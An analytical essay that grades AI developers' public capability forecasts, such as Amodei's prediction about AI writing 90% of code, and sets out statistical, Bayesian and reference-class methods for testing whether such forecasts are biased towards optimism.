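In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explained how it had predicted the model's performance before training ended. It first trained much smaller models and measured their loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text and is therefore lower for better models. It then fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and b is negative. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used.

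Suppose c is 1 and the rest of the loss falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in computing power. If the largest small model has a loss of 2.28, a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power should have a loss of 1 + 1.28 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.52. If its measured loss is 1.55, the forecast was too optimistic by 0.03.

OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, which it had sorted into six groups by difficulty. These predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Meta made a similar forecast for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast slightly underestimated the model's score on a test of science questions.

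An analyst can score such forecasts exactly, because the developer chooses the quantity, the test and the amount of computing power in advance. But a scaling law predicts how a model of a given size will perform, but not when anyone will build it, so these forecasts can't show whether developers are optimistic about dates. OpenAI also published its predictions together with the results, so readers can't tell whether it left out less successful ones. It said it planned to register predictions of various abilities before future large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

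### Eight predictions that have come due

The developers' best-known predictions for the next three years were much less exact. The table lists eight whose deadlines had passed by November 2026. Most of the wording comes from the transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, and from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects many people's predictions. The strict reading gives the words their broadest ordinary meaning, and the lenient reading gives them the narrowest plausible one.

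| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Partly met |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Undetermined | Met |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed | Possibly met |
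| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed | Can't fail, because of "may" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level, ASL-3 | End of 2025 | Undetermined | Met |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for certain Meta projects | April to October 2026 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), September 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Probably missed | Met early |
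| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI will have an automated AI research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Undetermined | Met |

None of the eight predictions came with a numerical probability. The list may also be too optimistic because of how the predictions were selected, as with the old predictions of human-level AI. Taylor gives the same warning about the 12 predictions for 2025 that she graded, nine of which overestimated AI. Her own prediction was too pessimistic because she had underestimated language models.

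Selection can also make developers' forecasting records look better than they are. Amodei told the CFR audience that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that AI models would help with programming and earn billions of dollars within five years. They may well have predicted this, but a speaker is more likely to recall an old prediction if it succeeded.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's prediction about programming is the easiest of the eight to follow over time, because Anthropic later published several figures. At the CFR event on 10 March 2025, he said "we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world where AI writes 90% of the code. The word "world" suggests he meant all programmers, but he introduced the prediction as something "we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience.

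The prediction failed as a claim about all code. In early September 2025, two reporters at The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from a chatbot's summary of industry surveys. The reporters also quoted a startup founder who thought that AI might be drafting 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps, but much less of the code that runs behind the scenes.

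The share was probably still below 90% four months later. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported figures of around 30% from Microsoft and Salesforce, though Microsoft's dated from April 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, expected most of the industry to match Anthropic "in the coming months", which implies that it had not yet done so.

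If Amodei meant only Anthropic, whether his prediction came true depends on which code is counted. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the claim that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the merged code (code added to a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but only around 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included scripts that people run once and discard, but Greenblatt thought this broader share was hard to measure and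 wasn't what most listeners would have understood by the claim.

Anthropic's later figures show when the company-wide share probably reached 90%:

- **January 2026:** Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson gave Nolan a range of 70% to 90%.
- **May 2026:** Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June.
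- **September 2026:** Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions, according to the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports.

The share probably passed 90% between June and September, since Anthropic would presumably have said so if it had already done so in May. This assumes that the last two figures measure the same thing, which isn't certain. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line of code or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that third parties haven't verified several of its internal measurements.

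To calculate a slip ratio, we need a single predicted wait. Greenblatt takes the middle of Amodei's range, 4.5 months, as his median.

| What counts as "the code" | When AI's share reached 90% | Actual wait (months) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on many Anthropic teams | By October 2025 | At most about 7 | At most 1.6 |
| All useful Anthropic code, including one-off scripts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
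| Merged code across Anthropic | June to September 2026 | 15 to 19 | 3.3 to 4.1 |
| All code everywhere | Not by January 2026 | More than 10 | More than 2.3 |

Amodei's prediction could have come true on time if it is read leniently, as a claim about many teams, because nobody has published the date when those teams first reached 90%. If it was about merged code, it was wrong by 10 to 14 months. Measuring from the end of his range instead of the middle would lower the slip ratio for merged code to between 2.5 and 3.1, which is still a large miss.

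Greenblatt was also too optimistic. In October 2025 he estimated that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, or by about 10 June 2026. Judging by merged code, he would be right only if the share passed 90% in the first days of June. He still did much better than Amodei. By his own estimate he would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei, meaning he gave slightly more than twice as much probability to what had happened by then.

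Amodei's follow-up forecast was more cautious than many people remember. He said that within twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code. Two months after that deadline, AI was still writing somewhere above 80% of the code at Anthropic. Because he said only that this may happen, a shortfall would not prove the forecast wrong.

Part of Amodei's forecast held up. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how it should fit with other code, and that this would make them more productive. Anthropic similarly describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

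The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of this gain. Greenblatt guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Taylor graded Amodei's prediction as false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its prospectus, the company reports an average for the third quarter that is more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not be comparable, because a few very heavy users of AI could raise an average without changing how much code a typical engineer merges.

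### Intelligence, agents and a full day's work

Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 is hard to grade, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. Taylor calls it mostly false. By then AI had beaten nearly everyone at some kinds of test, so a lenient grader could give Musk partial credit, but AI still failed at tasks that many people find easy. In 2025 Musk made a more ambitious prediction, that an AI "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and would otherwise arrive the next year "for sure".

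Altman's prediction appeared in his blog post *Reflections*, where he also expected the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to "materially change the output of companies". At Anthropic this happened in 2025, when the amount of code merged per engineer began to rise after four flat years. Altman was right if one company is enough, but he may have meant companies in general, and he didn't say how many would have to change or by how much.

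Later data from Anthropic show how much the choice of threshold matters. Agents' working hours first exceeded those of the human staff in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the threshold is that agents work more hours than people at one leading company, Altman's forecast came true about three months late, a slip ratio of 1.2. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. But hours exaggerate what agents contribute, because agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

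Amodei's safety prediction was about AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's label for models that could help an unskilled person make biological or similar weapons. He told the CFR audience in March 2025 that "we may actually hit that this year". Two months later, Anthropic introduced the matching safeguards with Claude Opus 4, describing them as a precaution. A lenient grader can count this as a hit because the company acted as if the prediction had come true, but Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

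Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code going into Meta's own AI research, and added that he didn't mean autocomplete. The prediction is plausible, since AI was writing more than half of Anthropic's merged code well within that period. But grading it would require Meta's figures for its AI research code.

Schrittwieser's prediction about full days of work can be checked against a better measure. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, called its 50% and 80% time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. By that measure, models passed eight hours just over four months after Schrittwieser's forecast, less than the nine months he had allowed. The slip ratio is about 0.5, so he was too cautious.

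But few people would say an employee can work for a full day if they fail at half of their day-long tasks. The 80% horizon is much shorter. In late 2025 Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got 16 hours at 50% reliability, but only 3 hours at 80%. At that ratio, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 43 hours to manage eight hours at 80%. In spring 2026 METR estimated that the next major Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which would be roughly three hours or more at 80%. Schrittwieser's prediction therefore probably failed at 80% reliability. If the 80% horizon was three hours in the spring and doubled every four months, it would have reached eight hours in autumn 2026, giving a slip ratio of about 1.4.

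METR's tasks are easier to check than most office work, and Greenblatt guesses that horizons on real tasks inside an AI company are about half as long. With that adjustment, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete six-hour tasks with 50% reliability, and Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least eight hours. Schrittwieser would then have been narrowly right.

The final prediction in the table was OpenAI's internal goal, announced in October 2025, of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI warned at the time that it might fail completely. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The slip ratio is about 0.9. However, Help Net Security reported that more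 than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so outsiders can't confirm that a stricter judge would have agreed.

### Predictions that are still open

Several other prominent predictions were not yet due in November 2026.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Stated probability |
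|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence | End of 2026 | "for sure" |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | None |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher (a goal) | March 2028 | None |
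| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 50% |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI during the current US presidential term | January 2029 | "probably" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70% to 80% |

Some of these predictions will be no easier to grade when they come due. Nobody can observe an infinitely long task, so the grade for Suleyman's prediction will depend on what people accept as a substitute. Amodei's January 2026 prediction has the same problem as his earlier one. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company's engineers still set its goals and review its work, so AI isn't yet doing the whole job there.

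OpenAI made a more modest forecast in late 2025, when it said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. The forecast came true early in the year. In April, for example, Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents had worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but the forecast only called for very small discoveries.

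### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition of powerful AI included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In September 2025, co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company still held roughly this view. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also by Greenblatt, is an attempt to make the forecast precise enough to test.

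Amodei describes powerful AI as able to use a computer as a person does, carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt infers that such a system could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would consider the forecast false if AI obviously can't automate any of the three by the start of July 2027. If it can automate one, people could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

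Anthropic didn't attach a probability to its prediction. Greenblatt notes that "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, but that other statements from the company use weaker words such as "could", and he settles on about 50%. Amodei's remarks at the CFR event allow a rough check. He was 70% to 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in two to four years. Assuming this means 75% within four years, and that each year has the same chance of success if it hasn't happened already, the chance that it takes longer than two years is √0.25, or 50%. The chance that it happens by March 2027 is therefore also 50%. If Amodei thought success was more likely in later years, the figure would be lower.

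A failure in 2027 would be weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement if the company meant a 50% chance, but much stronger evidence if it meant 90%. Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

To avoid waiting until 2027, he listed what should happen earlier if powerful AI were to arrive in March of that year. The list is his own reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it.

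| Date | What Greenblatt's timeline requires | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most day-long engineering tasks, and engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Staff estimated about 4 times as much output |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks, and engineers work almost 3 times as fast | Anthropic expected tasks lasting days to come into range during 2026 |
| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks lasting many months, and engineers work 5 times as fast | Claude led 26% of AI research and development work (August) |
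| February 2027 | AI carries out virtually all AI research and development | Not yet due |

The spring milestones were roughly on schedule, and the trend that made Greenblatt sceptical was too slow. He expected METR's 50% horizon to reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had reached at least that by May. But by summer, progress seems to have fallen behind the timeline. In June 2026, when the timeline required AI to handle two-week tasks, Anthropic said that AI could handle tasks lasting weeks in 2027.

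The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It is far from virtually all research, but the forecast could still come true because it allows for rapid acceleration near the end. *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company said in its amended prospectus that its forecasts for future models, though not current ones, suggested it could soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster AI-driven progress. The company also warned that its data arrive with a delay, so it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. Even people inside the company may then be unable to grade the forecast on the day it comes due.

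### Numerical forecasts in 2026

None of the 16 predictions in the tables of past and future deadlines came with a fitted curve and a number to compare with the result, as the GPT-4 forecasts did. Anthropic came closer in *When AI builds itself*, which extrapolates METR's time horizon. The company observes that the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months and says that, if this continues, AI could in 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks.

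Anthropic doesn't give a more exact date, but we can calculate one. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, the horizon after m months would be

12 × 2^(m/4) hours.

It would reach a 40-hour working week after about seven months, in October 2026, and two working weeks after about eleven, in February 2027. The forecast also allows for a considerable slowdown. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, two-week tasks would become feasible in October 2027.

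This is still a looser forecast than those in the GPT-4 report. Anthropic writes that AI systems "could be capable" of such tasks. It also refers to tasks that models can "reliably" complete, but the 12-hour figure is a 50% horizon. At 80% reliability, the same calculation would give a much later date.

There may also be no accurate measurement to compare the forecast with. METR said Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Unless someone builds a set of much longer tasks and times skilled people on them, analysts in 2027 will have to judge the forecast from examples and company statements, as they did with the share of code.

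## Applying the tests to the developers' record

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* contains the most convenient public record for testing optimism about AI. She graded twelve predictions about 2025 by different people, including the heads of two AI companies. The predictions look strongly optimistic, but they provide little evidence about AI developers as a group.

### Taylor's twelve predictions

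| Speaker | Prediction | Taylor's grade | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | AI will still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy | False | Too cautious |
| teortaxesTex | A model as good as OpenAI's o3 will fit into 256 GB of memory by September | False, but close | Too optimistic |
| Jack Gallagher | Most developers will have dropped Adam, a standard training algorithm, by October | Partially correct | Unclear |
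| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any single human | Mostly false | Too optimistic |
| Aidan McLaughlin | An OpenAI model will solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics (60% likely) | False | Too optimistic |
| Victor Taelin | His company will have an AI that proves theorems as well as he does | False | Too optimistic |
| Gary Marcus | No AI system will manage more than four of a list of hard tasks | Correct | None |
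| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code by September | False in the relevant sense | Too optimistic |
| kimmonismus | In six months, an improved version of the AI agent Manus will replace half of white-collar jobs | False | Too optimistic |
| Miles Brundage | AI will become capable of causing a very serious incident | Likely false | Too optimistic |
| Testingthewaters | A small model that never stops learning will match GPT-4 within six months | False | Too optimistic |
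| chatgpt21 | AI will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | False (37.2%) | Too optimistic |

Nine of the ten clear misses were too optimistic. Brundage's miss is included in the nine because he expected a dangerous ability earlier than it seems to have arrived, although he plainly didn't want it. A one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 11/1,024, or 0.011.

That p-value assumes each miss could have fallen on either side, which isn't true here. Ten of the twelve people said something would happen by a deadline. They could be wrong only if the event was late, because an early arrival counts as a hit. The other two, Taylor and Marcus, said AI would still be unable to do something, so they could be wrong only by being too cautious. The nine-to-one split therefore partly reflects how many people made each kind of prediction.

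A better test is to compare the misses with the speakers' confidence. Only McLaughlin gave a probability. If each of the ten predictions of an advance had a 60% chance of coming true, the chance of nine or more misses would be 0.002, assuming independent outcomes and counting Gallagher's partial success as a hit. It would be 0.046 at 40% and 0.15 at 30%. Most of the ten people sounded more than 40% confident, and Taelin was willing to bet up to 100k. This is fairly good evidence that the ten, taken together, expected too much of 2025.

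### How much of this concerns developers

Musk runs xAI and Amodei runs Anthropic, so both clearly count as developers. The others are harder to classify. Four posted under pseudonyms, and Taylor doesn't give anyone's employer. Brundage had worked at OpenAI but left in 2024, before he made his prediction.

McLaughlin probably hadn't joined OpenAI when he made his prediction in 2024, since in late November of that year he still described himself as the leader of Topology, a start-up. An analyst could easily mistake the prediction for an insider's, because a recent version of his website says that he does research at OpenAI. He could still count as a developer, because Topology had released its own language model product. Taelin could also count as one, because he was predicting what his own company would build.

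The record contains two misses under the narrow definition and four under the broad one. All of them were too optimistic, but a sign test on four or fewer errors can't reach significance at the 5% level.

Some of the predictions also depend on one another. If AI had become smarter than any human in 2025, as Musk predicted, it would probably also have passed the exam, solved a famous mathematical problem, replaced many white-collar workers and written most code. Counting those five predictions as one leaves six misses on the full list, five of them optimistic, and raises the p-value to 0.11. Merging only Musk's prediction and the one about white-collar jobs gives 0.020. Both groupings are defensible, so an analyst who chose between them after calculating the p-values could reach either conclusion.

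The remaining problem is how Taylor selected the predictions. She calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. She collected the five predictions from 2024 before their deadlines, so she didn't choose them with hindsight. But bold predictions were still more likely to attract her attention.

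If misses among all predictions about AI are equally likely to be optimistic or cautious, but an optimistic miss is twice as likely to get onto the list, then each miss on the list has a two-thirds chance of being optimistic. The last column of the table uses this probability instead of one half.

| Record | Optimistic misses | p-value | p-value with twofold selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 9 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
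| Full list, five related predictions merged | 5 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Developers, broad definition | 4 of 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Musk and Amodei only | 2 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Even weaker selection would remove the significant result. The p-value for the full list rises above 0.05 when optimistic misses are a little over one and a half times as likely to be included. The nine speakers' predictions were still wrong, but this sensitivity to selection means we can't generalise from them to less striking predictions, whether by other developers or by the same people.

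### A procedure for testing developers

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by making the main decisions before seeing any outcomes. The order of these decisions matters because each one limits how much the later ones can influence the result.

1. Define which statements count. The rule could be every dated prediction about AI that the chief executives and chief scientists of five named companies make in recorded interviews and official posts during 2027. The speaker's job on the day of the prediction should decide whether it belongs in the record. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* suggested writing a program to gather the testable predictions of about 100 prominent people. This would stop the analyst from picking memorable quotations, though some people become prominent by making bold predictions.
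2. Fix the wording and the rules for grading. For Amodei's prediction, the rules would have to say whose code counts and how to measure AI's share of it. Where possible, they should ask when the share reaches 90% and not just whether it does so by September, so that an early arrival shows up as an error too. Statements that can't fail, such as those that say only that something "may" happen, should go on a separate list, and the analyst should report how many there are.
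3. Hide the speakers' names from the graders. Someone who distrusts Musk may grade an ambiguous claim more harshly when his name is on it. Two people should grade each prediction separately, and the analyst should report how often they disagree. Graders will recognise famous quotations, but mixing in similar predictions by outsiders makes guessing harder.
4. Keep predictions whose events haven't happened. A grade of "false" at the deadline hides how late the event is. According to Taylor, a model that scored about as well as o3 arrived in the last quarter of 2025, so teortaxesTex seems to have been wrong by three months at most, whereas some of the other events may be decades away. Recording each open prediction as a lower limit on the error preserves this difference.
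5. Group related claims. The analyst should decide which predictions depend on the same event before anyone grades them, and then use one result per group, such as the earliest prediction or the average error.
6. Choose the test. For predicted dates, this could be a t-test or a Wilcoxon test on the logarithms of the slip ratios. For stated probabilities, the analyst can compare the expected number of events with the actual number. Anyone who plans to check the record every year should use e-values.
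7. Report an interval, and give the results under both a strict and a lenient reading of the predictions.

The last step would have made a large difference to the developers' eight predictions whose deadlines had passed by November 2026. Under the strict reading, four were wrong or probably wrong, all in the optimistic direction. Two of the four were Amodei's forecasts about code, and counting them as one claim leaves three misses and a p-value of 0.125. The 90% interval for the long-run share of misses that are optimistic is then 37% to 100%. Under the lenient reading, the only clear error is Schrittwieser's, which was too cautious, and the interval is 0% to 95%. Both intervals include 50%, and neither accounts for the lack of a fixed rule for choosing the eight predictions.

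### Combining a short record with a prior

A significance test uses only the record, while a Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible bias was before anyone looked at the record. The result, called the posterior, describes how plausible each bias is afterwards.

Suppose the prior for the forecaster's bias is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. The record contains n independent forecasts with noise σ and an average error ē. The posterior is then also normal, with a mean of

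w × ē + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The weight w depends on how uncertain each source is. The estimate stays close to the observed average when σ²/n is small, because the record is long or the noise is low, and moves towards the prior mean when the record is short and noisy, which statisticians call shrinkage. The posterior standard deviation is √w × σ/√n.

If ten forecasts have an average error of 1.5 years and noise of 3 years, the variance of the average is 9/10 = 0.9. An analyst who considers optimism and excessive caution equally likely, and expects most biases to be no more than a year or so, might use a prior of 0 ± 1 year. The weight on the observed average, w, is then 1/1.9, or 0.53, and the estimated bias is 0.53 × 1.5, or about 0.8 years. The posterior standard deviation is 0.69 years, so zero lies 1.15 standard deviations below the estimate, and the probability that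 the forecaster is optimistic is 87%.

An analyst who already expected about a year of optimism might use a prior of 1 ± 1 year. The estimate is then 0.53 × 1.5 + 0.47 × 1, or about 1.3 years, and the probability of optimism is 97%. A one-sided test on the same record gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The second analyst's prior already gave an 84% chance of optimism, so the final 97% is less impressive than it looks. The record multiplied the odds of optimism by about 5.5 for this analyst and by about 7 for the first, so the two disagree mainly because their priors differed.

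A longer record reduces the disagreement. The table keeps the average error at 1.5 years and changes only the number of forecasts.

| Independent forecasts | Prior 0 ± 1: estimated bias (years) | Chance of optimism | Prior 1 ± 1: estimated bias (years) | Chance of optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 62% | 1.1 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 87% | 1.3 | 97% |
| 40 | 1.2 | More than 99% | 1.4 | More than 99% |

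With only two forecasts, as many as Taylor's list contains from Musk and Amodei, both analysts end up close to where they started.

Shrinkage also counteracts the exaggeration in significant results from short records, provided that the prior is realistic. But it can't correct for selection, because the formula treats the record as a fair sample. If optimistic forecasts were more likely to enter the record, the average of 1.5 years is already too high.

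### Reference class forecasting

One source of realistic priors is the record of similar forecasts by other people. Planners already use such records to correct individual forecasts, a method known as reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and divides it into three steps. The planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

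Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members estimated it would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He said about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had made one of the short estimates himself, and he saw no reason to think this team was better than the others. The team finished after eight years, a slip ratio of about 4 measured from the middle of its estimates.

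Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects show how much the results can vary between classes.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 |

The British government began requiring corrections based on such data in 2004. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget has to add 32% to the estimated cost of a road, or 57% for a railway. If a 50% chance is enough, the additions are 15% and 40%. The first recorded use was a review of a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The line's promoter had estimated a cost of about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for unforeseen costs and optimism. The reviewers calculated that even a 50% chance of staying within budget would require £357 million, and an 80% chance £400 million.

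Flyvbjerg describes the method as moving a forecaster's best guess towards the average of the class, which is also a form of shrinkage. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the correction should be larger when predictions are unreliable. The Bayesian formula gives a noisy record less weight on the same principle.

A prior for one forecaster's bias should describe only how much bias varies between forecasters, so an analyst can't copy a row of the table into it. The standard deviation of 38.4 points for rail describes individual projects, and part of it is noise that would exist even if every forecaster had the same bias. If the noise had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard deviation of bias between forecasters would be √(38.4² − 30²), or about 24 points. Using 38.4 would make the prior too vague and the shrinkage too weak. To separate bias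 from noise, the analyst needs several forecasts from each of many forecasters.

The evidence on the method is mostly favourable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method often gave more accurate cost estimates than conventional methods. In one of these articles, Bordley used the reference class as a Bayesian prior and combined it with a forecast from a model of the project. The combination had a lower error than either source alone, although Bordley tested it on simulated decisions. But a study of a large Danish public project found no improvement, and a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some worthwhile projects as well as some bad ones.

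### When other people's errors decide the case

A developer could reasonably object that a prior taken from railways or other companies makes the result depend on other people's errors. Suppose a developer has made ten forecasts with an average error of exactly zero. With noise of 3 years and a prior of 1 ± 1 year, the estimated bias is still about half a year, and the probability that the developer is optimistic is 75%. This apparent optimism comes entirely from the prior, since the developer's own record shows none.

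A prior of 0 ± 1 year is also an assumption about forecasters in general, so leaving out the reference class doesn't remove the problem. That prior would be a strange choice for someone who knew that most similar forecasts had been too optimistic. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the estimate is for. A government deciding when to have new rules ready needs the most accurate date it can get, so it should use everything it knows about similar forecasts. Someone who accuses a particular developer of bias should rely on that developer's own record, or at least show how the conclusion changes under different priors.

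Flyvbjerg would let project managers use a smaller correction only if they have evidence that they estimate costs much better than their colleagues did. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly warns that adjustments without objective evidence could bring the optimism back. This burden of proof seems right for public money, where the planner benefits from a low estimate. But a forecaster with a short record can hardly ever meet it, even if the forecasts are unbiased.

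Choosing a reference class for AI developers is even harder. Railway budgets and predictions of human-level AI would both suggest optimism, while the 2025 forecasts of AI companies' revenue would suggest too much caution, so an analyst could get a prior of either sign by changing the class. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that finding the right class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to use projects of similar novelty and complexity as the class for fusion power plants, none of which existed. This could work for AI too, but people would disagree about which projects are similar. A narrow class fits better but contains fewer projects, so its average is less reliable.

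Critics also dispute what the averages mean. According to the review, Love and colleagues attribute many overruns to complexity and honest error rather than systematic bias, and some studies have found pessimism. Project sponsors can also defeat the correction by lowering their first estimates when they know someone will raise them later. Developers could do the same if readers routinely added 50% to their time estimates.

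### Records that developers could publish

These arguments about priors would matter much less if developers published more of their own forecasts. Google's internal prediction markets show that a large company can collect enough of them. Employees traded contracts that paid out if a particular event happened, so a contract's price was an estimate of the event's probability. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reports that the markets covered over 60% of Google's company-wide quarterly goals. These goals had to be measurable, such as launching a product by a certain month or reaching a certain number of users, so they were easy to grade.

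The record was large enough to test for bias with high power, and it showed that the market prices were too optimistic, though the optimism had disappeared by the end of the period studied. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. Longer-serving engineers at the company's headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. In an earlier paper on the same markets, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees tended to be on the optimistic side, and that optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price rose.

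Employees' forecasts in the markets could also differ from the company's goals. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and an executive told a company meeting that employees had been betting heavily against the hire. An outsider who saw only the official goals would have concluded that the company was far too optimistic, even though many of its employees expected it to miss this goal.

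AI developers could produce such a record by keeping a simple list, without running a market. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* notes that corporate markets have had mixed results. Each quarter, a company could write down its probabilities for benchmark scores, its median dates for internal milestones and the dates it had publicly announced for them. It could publish the list a year later to protect its plans. To prove that nobody had edited the list, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) on the day it wrote the list. The list would have to include cancelled and overdue projects. The company could leave out secret projects, as Google's markets did, if it excluded them before making the forecasts and said how many there were.

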